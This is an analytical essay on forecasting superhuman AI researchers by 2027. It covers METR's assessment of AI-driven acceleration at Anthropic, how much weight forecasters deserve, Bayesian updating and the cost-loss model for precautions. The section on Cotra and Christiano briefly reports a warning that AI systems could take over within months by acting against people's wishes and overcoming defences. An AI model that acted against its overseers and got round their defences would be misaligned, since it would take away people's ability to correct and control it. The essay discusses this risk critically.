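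Forecasts also vary by region. The 2017 paper reports that the forecasts of Asian and North American respondents differed far more from each other than its overall results did from those of another expert survey. Experts in both regions read the same research, so technical knowledge probably can't explain all of that difference. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton has called optimism and pessimism about AI largely a matter of temperament, and has attributed his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

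People inside the companies know things that surveyed academics don't. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up much. Including unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend and raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate. He was surprised that METR's report shocked so many people, because company staff had been saying much the same thing for months.

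Private knowledge gives insiders an advantage in forecasting the next few months, and outsiders can check those forecasts when the models come out. But insiders decide which evidence to release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and that the company removed the most important evidence from their report, saying it would help competitors. METR also needs the company's permission for access. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than Anthropic's unsupported word, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

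The linguist Emily Bender objects to how "expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists treat everyone in the industry with awe, whether they predict paradise or extinction, but ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Prospect's example is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off an international debate in September. Hinton then told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a colleague's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only "Wow".

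Bender is right that she and Hinton are experts on different things, and that building AI doesn't qualify anyone to predict what governments and employers will do with it. A radiologist could have corrected Hinton's 2016 forecast in one conversation. But her complaint doesn't show that the industry is wrong about how fast its systems are improving, and its engineers are well placed to judge that. Journalists would do better to choose experts who know the subject of the claim, and to ask Hinton or anyone else how they arrived at a number.

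### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products. The technology writer Paris Marx calls apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates what the products can do and distracts from their ordinary harms. The investor Marc Andreessen suspects that some executives want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, thinks many of the warnings were well meant but gave the companies "essentially free publicity".

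Companies do have something to gain from warning that their products might take over the world. The warnings make the products sound more valuable, and investors who believe that AGI is close will pay more for a share in the company. But warnings can also bring restrictions and unwelcome attention from governments. Marcus himself argues that talk of world-changing AI made the American government more determined to control it, and that Anthropic lost out to OpenAI after refusing some military uses.

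Marketing is a poor explanation for the belief behind warnings about AI, though it may well explain how a company words a press release. If it were the main explanation, most warnings should come from people with something to sell, but Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before ChatGPT, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress that people in policy debates often treat AGI as a "marketing ploy" while the companies' scientists pursue it as "an entirely serious goal".

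Staff who resign usually give up a high salary and often shares. Coxon left before his shares had vested, according to the broadcaster NDTV. People who resign may gain attention, a book contract or a job at a nonprofit. Resigning is still good evidence that they are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Victor Taelin was presumably sincere when he offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he was wrong.

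The weight a resignation deserves also depends on how many people could have resigned. Suppose the chance that at least one of several thousand employees would leave in alarm is 95% if the danger is severe and 60% if it isn't. One resignation then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Resignations by many senior people who had seen the same unpublished results would be far stronger evidence, especially if they had not persuaded one another.

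Wennerberg accepts that the people who warn of disaster are sincere, and asks why so few others believe them. When he raised the subject at a talk by Marx, the audience laughed. He blames the way safety researchers talk. In a long, carefully qualified post, one of them, Buck Shlegeris, put about a 20% chance on AI disrupting ordinary life within a year, perhaps by killing or enslaving people. Wennerberg writes that if he believed anything like that, he would be out of his mind. He finds protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates more convincing because they act afraid. He also suspects that some researchers secretly enjoy the drama of an apocalypse.

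This plausibly explains why the warnings fail to persuade, but it would be a bad way to judge them. A doctor can calmly give a patient a 20% chance of surviving and mean it. People also get used to danger, and few can stay terrified through years of working on it. Panic would not have made the forecast more accurate either. People's actions can help show whether they believe their own numbers, but only if those actions would make sense were the numbers right.

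### What sceptics gain

Sceptics have careers and reputations at stake too. Marcus is known for arguing that current methods won't lead to AGI, and their sudden success would damage his reputation. He quotes with approval another writer's claim that the forecasts of people who fear AI have been wrong "nearly without exception", which is hard to reconcile with the record on test scores. According to Todd, Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would make great progress in mathematics. But Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, a forecast that readers would miss if they dismissed all his forecasts because of his motives.

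Businesses can profit from doubt as easily as from hype. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes reports that AI will soon match the company's forecasters. It argues that the best results come from superforecasters working with AI, a conclusion that favors Good Judgment's business. The claim may still be right, and comparing the scores would test it. Political motives can also shape how people use forecasts. Townhall used Hinton's mistake about radiologists to argue against regulating AI, but his forecast failed because hospitals wanted more scans, which is little evidence about whether regulation works.

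Sceptics and believers also share an incentive to sound certain. Editors are more likely to print "AGI is a fantasy" or "AGI arrives next year" than "I give it 15%", and a forecaster who never states a probability can't get a bad Brier score.

### How far to discount a forecaster

A reader can move part of the way from their own estimate towards a forecaster's, depending on how far the forecaster has earned trust:

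new odds = reader's odds × (forecaster's odds / reader's odds)^w

The weight w runs from 0, which ignores the forecaster, to 1, which adopts the forecast completely. Suppose the reader starts at 4% and the forecaster says 60%:

| Weight | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 38% |
| 1 | 60% |

A weight of about 0.75 is reasonable for a forecaster with a long, published record on the same kind of question over a similar period. A weight of 0.5 is enough if the record is on a related question, such as test scores when the forecast is about automated research. A forecaster with no record, or a record only on unrelated questions, should get 0.25 or less. These are rules of thumb, and readers should apply them to sceptics too. If a reader's estimate is 12% and a sceptic with no record says 0.1%, a weight of 0.25 lowers the estimate to about 4%.

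A forecaster deserves less weight if they rely on evidence the reader has already counted, such as METR's chart. Members of a close group should also count as one forecaster. Mother Jones notes that two of the three alarmed people it quotes are married to each other, and that the wider circle is small.

When a forecaster usually predicts events too early, it is better to correct the dates than to distrust everything they say. If a group's predictions have come true at 65% of the expected pace, readers should multiply its waiting times by about one and a half, so twelve months becomes eighteen. They shouldn't then also give the group's forecasts less weight for usually being early.

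A forecaster's financial or personal motive can at most reduce the weight of the forecast to zero, which leaves the reader's own estimate unchanged. A company that had automated its own research would want to say so, but a company struggling to raise money would also want to make that claim. If both are about equally likely to make it, the claim's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reader needs to see the research.

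## A worked case: superhuman AI researchers in 2027

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts have dates, and "probably" implies more than 50%. It is harder to tell whether a SAR has arrived. Lifland and colleagues set the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so in January 2028 people will have to judge from indirect signs, such as how much of the research humans still direct. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

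Three months earlier, the same forecasters had expected a longer wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. They shortened their forecasts mainly because of a report METR published on 5 November.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Four researchers studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Zvi quotes their description of what Anthropic gave them, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computation and staffing, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews.

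Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend includes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

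METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. The researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and they were not confident in it.

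Most of the best evidence is missing from the public version. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

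Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate and to play down how much AI was speeding up its progress. It was about to sell shares to the public, but it had also promised to take extra precautions once AI doubled its rate of progress. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version was less certain. The company's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On this point, at least, Anthropic's public report was too cautious about the speed of its progress.

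### How firm the doubling is

The 1.9 estimate depends on what METR compared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores may have been misleadingly low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

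According to Infobae, METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts behind and catches up will show a rising growth rate even if AI contributes nothing to its research. METR's index also covers tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved fastest. But the estimate could be too low if AI has begun to automate more of the research since the latest models were trained.

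By a similar measure, OpenAI's recent speed-up was only about 17%. Anthropic may really have moved ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research, but the two companies' figures differ too much to establish a doubling as the rate for the whole industry.

### From a doubling to a date

Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the doubling was due to AI. If separate speed-ups multiply, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Everything else contributes a factor of about 1.15, and the two multiplied together give 2. The result is quite sensitive to both of METR's estimates:

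| Overall speed-up | AI's part, if it accounts for 50% | AI's part, if it accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Zvi reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The top two rows are close to that range, so the lower end of METR's estimates would hardly have surprised him.

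The forecasters then used their computer model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions about how AI affects research. Even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. They kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding, which applies Bayes' rule by counting cases. In half of these futures, a SAR arrived by February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this removed many futures in which the speed-up was growing even faster.

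They compared this with several simpler methods. Some of these depend on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on the pace of research | July or December 2027 |
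| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

Another model, by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can sustain runaway progress by improving software alone. That would put a SAR sometime in 2027, but it assumes that software improvements are enough, which sceptics dispute.

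These methods agree fairly well, but they mostly rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's progress is less unusual than it looks, most of them will be wrong together.

Filtering the simulations has another weakness. An event that was very unlikely under a model makes the model less credible. Suppose that before the report there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong about how AI speeds up research, and that METR's finding had a 30% chance if the model was badly wrong and a 4% chance if it was sound. The finding then raises the chance that the model is badly wrong from 10% to about 45%. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but say they reached no strong conclusions.

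In the filtered futures, AI also already has good research taste. In the median one, its taste matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. That fits poorly with METR's finding in November that none of the AI systems' designs for new tests were useful. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the ones METR tried, and designing tests is only one kind of research. But research taste is where a SAR would most have to improve on today's systems, so an optimistic assumption about it is a particular problem for the model.

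The forecasters' record for 2025 suggests multiplying their waiting times by one and a half. A wait of eight to ten months, until July or September 2027, becomes twelve to fifteen months, ending between November 2027 and February 2028. With this correction alone, their simplest method gives a SAR roughly an even chance of arriving in 2027. But the correction is based on a year when progress was slower than they expected, and in November they thought AI's effect on research was ahead of their original scenario.

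### Cotra's extrapolation and Christiano's warning

A simpler argument gives an even earlier date. Ajeya Cotra wrote in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the Anthropic project or see the unredacted report.

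A little arithmetic shows how such an extrapolation can work. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that every further two years' worth doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth takes six months, the one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and the whole series adds up to one year. More generally, if each block of progress multiplies the pace by *g*, the time left before progress becomes infinitely fast is:

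1 / (g − 1) years

If *g* is 1.4, the answer is two and a half years, and if *g* is 1.1, it is ten. If *g* is 1 or less, the series has no finite sum. Infinite speed is impossible, so the formula can't predict what would happen, but it shows that the date depends almost entirely on *g*. METR measured one increase in pace, which is not enough to show whether later increases will be as large. If good ideas get harder to find or experiments need more computation, *g* will fall.

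Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, is worried about what would follow. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or a government could be overthrown. According to Zvi, he also thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants development to pause until safety has improved greatly.

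Christiano's warning depends on more assumptions than the forecast of a SAR. The systems would also have to gain dangerous abilities quickly, act against people's wishes and overcome the defences in place. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's date and still give the disaster he warns of a low probability. He may know things about OpenAI's unpublished work that would justify his concern, but outsiders can't tell whether he does, and OpenAI's published figures show a much smaller speed-up than METR found at Anthropic.

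### Tadepalli's case for a smaller update

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but two weeks later he was less comfortable with them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why he thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly.

One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train Anthropic's models, but not in the computation researchers use for experiments. He thinks faster growth in experimental computation is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

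This could be an important part of the explanation, but Tadepalli expects it to matter about as much as AI's help. When speed-ups multiply, a factor of 1.24 is only about 31% of a doubling in speed. Experimental computation would need to have grown to about three times its trend to account for half, if its effect keeps the same form. If the overall speed-up was only about 1.5, a doubling of experimental computation would be enough. His claim is therefore plausible at the lower end of METR's range, but at the centre it would be true only if there had been a large, unreported increase in computation.

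The cause of the acceleration matters for the forecast because AI's help could compound, as better models do more of the work on their successors. But if much of the acceleration came from extra computation, which has to be bought, the pace will stop rising when Anthropic can no longer increase its spending so quickly.

#### How much AI helps each researcher

Tadepalli's other main target is a set of informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much faster the latest model made their work. The average answer reached 12 times in October. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra both used them to show that AI's help could account for the whole speed-up.

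No one can check the number until it is defined. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a "4x serial labor acceleration" as one where a company would be equally happy with AI or with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

Tadepalli calculated that, on this definition, a speed-up of 7 would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. His figures fit a rule that making everyone *s* times faster is worth as much as having *s*² times as many people, because extra people partly duplicate one another's work. With a speed-up of 7, one researcher with AI would be worth 7², or 49, without it, so the company could lose 48 of every 49, about 98%. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would not agree to that trade.

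When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The same rule gives that figure, since the team would keep 60% of its staff and the square root of 1/0.6 is 1.29. In Greenblatt's model, that speed-up would make overall progress just 10–12% faster.

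However, the comparison is with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever that model already contributed. It also comes from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Even so, his argument is a good reason to ignore the figure of 12. Someone who finishes one report in a day instead of a week may sincerely remember a fivefold speed-up, but most of their work over the year won't speed up that much.

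#### From automated research to top experts

Even if METR is right, its report covers only AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that the resulting systems will quickly master everything else, because progress in other fields may require data that nobody has collected. An AI can run a thousand programming experiments overnight, but it may have to wait months to learn whether a treatment worked or a negotiating strategy succeeded.

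The AI Futures Project's model assumes that more AI research is enough to get from a SAR to TED-AI. If that is wrong, a SAR could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI many years later. METR's report contains almost no evidence on this question, so it should not change anyone's estimate of how long the step will take. Tadepalli's objection to this assumption is the strongest of those Tadepalli raises, because it holds whatever is in Anthropic's redacted data.

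He also cites the recovery of Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models have done very well on tests after many people had dismissed the company. If unreleased AI systems were the main source of progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. The recovery counts against the idea that the leader's advantage is already compounding, but it is only weak evidence against automation within a year, since DeepMind may have had better internal models than outsiders thought, or made up for weaker ones with computation and good ideas.

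Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the success rates of AI agents at OpenAI and Google, which are far lower than standard tests would suggest. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published the same kind of detail, so his evidence doesn't refute METR's. It does show that AI agents can score well on tests and still get modest results in real research, which matters because METR's central measure was a set of test scores.

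### Whether the update was due earlier

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most people who changed their forecasts in November moved them in the right direction, but should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

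Some of the evidence was available earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5. But the evidence became clearer during the year. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. He noted that one impressive model, Claude Mythos, might owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training computation. METR's access let it test that explanation and reject it for the later trend.

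Anthropic's claim was also weaker evidence before anyone outside the company had examined its data, particularly with a share sale approaching. Readers who believed the claim in September had little to revise when METR largely confirmed it in November. Those who had waited for an independent check were not being complacent, and they now had good reason to respond.

### Combining the pieces

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Just before METR published its report, a hypothetical reader gave a SAR a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. That is more than someone relying only on base rates would give, but much less than the AI Futures Project gives now.

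The next step is to estimate how much more probable the finding was if a SAR is coming in 2027 than if one isn't. Kokotajlo's figure of less than 4% shows only that the finding was surprising. Suppose it had a 10% chance if a SAR is coming by then and a 3.3% chance if not, since a slow start, extra experiments or an acceleration that soon fades could also produce it. The overall chance is then 4%, and the likelihood ratio is 3. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

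Five days later, the reader sees the AI Futures Project's forecast. The forecasters say that their biggest single source was METR's report, which the reader has already counted. Tripling the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%, would count that report twice. Tripling them once more for Cotra's statement and again for Christiano's would bring them to 81 to 9, or 90%, even though no one had measured anything new. Cotra also thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post, so these views partly come from one conversation.

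The AI Futures Project adds something to METR's finding, because its forecasters worked out what the finding might imply. If the reader takes their forecast as 60% and gives it a weight of 0.1 in the formula for trusting forecasters, the probability rises from 25% to about 28%. The example below keeps 25%, because the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the other numbers.

TED-AI requires a further step. Suppose that if a SAR arrives by the end of 2027, there is a 50% chance that TED-AI does too. The chance of both is then 25% × 50%, or 12.5%. Even 50% may be generous, because a SAR that arrived in September would leave less than four months to reach TED-AI. To reach 35%, the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI, the reader would first have to raise the 25% estimate for a SAR, because a system that can do virtually every cognitive task can also do AI research.

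All these figures assume that development continues at full speed. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, and governments might require it to. If the reader thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to push a SAR past 2027, the 25% estimate falls to 15%. Such a delay would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

### Why foreseeable updates must balance

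People who follow AI news often expect the next report to alarm them. If they can already predict how the report will change their estimate, they should change it now. A person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose a reader is at 20% and sees a one-in-four chance that a report next spring will raise this to 60%. The other outcome must then bring the probability down to *x*, where:

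0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × x = 20%

This gives an *x* of about 7%. Out of 100 such situations, a SAR arrives in 20. The alarming report appears in 25, and a SAR arrives in 60% of those, or 15. That leaves 5 arrivals among the 75 situations without an alarming report, which is about 7%. A reader who plans to jump to 60% after an alarming report but stay at 20% after a reassuring one makes an error that will push the estimate upwards over time, whatever happens.

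The same rule makes Mowshowitz's criticism more precise. Suppose someone was 80% sure in September that METR would find a doubling, and knew that this finding would move their forecast to 25%. Their September forecast should already have been at least 20%, because 80% of 25% is 20% and the other outcome can only add to that. People who expected a much smaller speed-up could reasonably change their forecasts a lot in November, though they may have been wrong to expect so little.

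It also applies to evidence that favours sceptics. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes their distress at METR's report. OpenAI's more modest figures appeared later that month. Anyone who had raised their estimate because Anthropic's progress had doubled should have lowered it at least a little when OpenAI, a direct competitor, reported nothing similar.

However, a run of changes in one direction does not prove that a forecaster made a mistake. The reader at 20% has a three-in-four chance of lowering the estimate next time, but the estimate is still fair because the possible rise is larger than the possible fall. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters moved their dates earlier after moving them later in 2025. They moved them slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. Cotra predicted in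 January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Three or four revisions in the same direction could be chance, especially when they respond to the same trend. If they continue through 2027, the forecasters will probably have been adjusting too slowly.

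### What could change the answer in 2027

The table starts from the example's 25% and 12.5% and changes one assumption at a time. The alternative numbers are illustrative too. The first test uses an earlier milestone from the AI Futures Project, the *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

| Assumption in the example | Alternative | Result | What would test it in 2027 |
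|---|---|---|---|
| A SAR by the end of 2027 had a 10% chance before METR's report | 3%, or 30% | SAR: 8%, or 56% | Whether an automated coder arrives by the middle of the year, as it should if a SAR is close behind |
| The doubling is more than a recovery from a slow start, so the likelihood ratio is 3 | Ratio of 1.5 | SAR: 14% | Whether the speed-up across all developers rises from 1.4 towards 2 |
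| AI caused most of the speed-up | Experimental computation caused about half, so the ratio is 2 | SAR: 18% | Whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising when its experimental computation grows no faster than before |
| Progress on well-specified tasks carries over to research taste | It carries over poorly, so the ratio is 1.5 | SAR: 14% | Whether METR's staff start using tests that AI designed, and whether agents succeed 80% of the time on much longer research tasks |
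| Nobody slows development by much | 40% chance of a slowdown that delays a SAR past 2027 | SAR: 15% | Whether companies or governments agree on limits and keep to them |
| TED-AI follows a SAR within the year half the time | 20%, or 80% | TED-AI: 5%, or 20% | Whether gains in AI research quickly bring similar gains in fields such as law and medicine, without years of new data |

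## Deciding what a forecast justifies

A reader who thinks there is a 25% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 still has to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such decisions, the *cost-loss model*, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a harm has probability p and would cost L. A precaution costs C and prevents a fraction r of the loss. People who do nothing expect to lose pL on average. People who take the precaution pay C and still expect to lose p(1 − r)L. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when:

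p > C / (rL)

If C is 1, L is 100 and r is 0.1, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 10%. The other rows change one number at a time:

| Cost of precaution (C) | Loss (L) | Fraction prevented (r) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.1 | 200%, so never worth it |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 50% |
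| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 100% |

Arguments about AI are mostly about the probability of harm (p) and the size of the loss (L), but the share of the loss a measure would prevent (r) can matter just as much. In this example, a measure that prevents only 1% of the loss isn't worth its cost unless the harm is certain.

The p in this rule is the probability of the harm, which is lower than the probability that the technology arrives. Suppose the reader thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would have a 20% chance of causing the loss. If the chance of such a researcher is 25%, the chance of the loss by that route is 25% × 20%, or 5%. The precaution in the first row would then not be worth taking, but an equally effective one at less than half the price would be.

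Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as small. But passengers would refuse to board such a plane partly because they lose little by staying on the ground. A patient with a fatal disease might sensibly accept an operation that kills one patient in ten.

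The rule also treats C as fixed, but for AI it probably depends on how powerful the technology becomes. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the same AI that could help design a deadly virus could help develop a vaccine against it, so hampering AI might deprive people of the tools they need against other threats. Slowing AI would sacrifice far more if it was about to cure diseases than if it was about to stall anyway. Anyone who expects very powerful AI should therefore use a high figure for C as well as for L when judging a pause.

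Because the rule uses averages, it counts a 1% chance of losing everything as no worse than a certain loss of 1%, even though nobody recovers from losing everything. It also ignores who pays and who benefits. A company might pay most of the cost of a precaution while the public gets most of the protection, which helps to explain why they disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

### False alarms and missed alarms

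Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, whenever the boy calls them, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. If the villagers always save the sheep, the boy should call them whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. He could then serve the village well even if as many as nine in ten of his calls were false.

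A false alarm began in February 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of swine flu. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided about $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. No pandemic occurred, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

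The decision may still have been reasonable in March. If there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths, the programme would have saved 1,000 lives on average, at $135,000 each, which compares well with many safety regulations. A better criticism is that the officials treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision. Some experts suggested storing the vaccine until the virus appeared elsewhere. This would have given less protection if the flu had spread quickly, but it would have spared the 400 people who became ill.

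In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes a missed alarm at Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra fuel. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed. The navy had evacuated the people of nearby Rongelap Atoll before much smaller tests in 1946, but in 1954 it didn't evacuate them until about two days after the explosion.

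Moving fewer than a hundred people for a few weeks would have cost almost nothing compared with a bomb test. The planners didn't do it because their calculations wrongly showed little danger. A very low estimate of risk should therefore include the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. If a calculation puts a danger at 0.01%, but there is a 2% chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the danger is really 10%, the overall risk is about 0.2%, or about twenty times the calculated figure.

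Both sides in the AI debate list such cases. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, contrasts leaded petrol and Chornobyl, where people ignored a danger, with Malthus's predictions of overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. Y2K is a doubtful example of a false alarm. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* says that talk of an apocalypse made the bug seem beyond human control, but also that the fault was real and took substantial work to repair. When a precaution prevents harm, people may later conclude that the warning was false.

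False alarms also make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that ignores more warnings the more often they turn out false. If people obeyed 30% of warnings issued at a 30% chance of danger, 60% of those issued at 60%, and so on, forecasters should wait to warn until the chance reached about 58%, even when the precaution was very cheap. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings. But the 58% figure assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When high probabilities were rare and the public was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5%. AI catastrophes are surely closer to this case, so people who fear one have little to gain by keeping quiet until they are nearly certain. They would do better to say "10%" when they mean 10%, so that nobody takes the warning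 as a prediction that the disaster will happen.

### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible person should live as if God exists, because doing so requires only a finite sacrifice for a possible infinite reward. The cost-loss rule creates a similar problem even when the stakes are finite. The probability needed to justify action falls towards zero as the possible loss, L, grows, so someone can justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

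*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do so. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. On average, Pascal would gain 100 days and give up one. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

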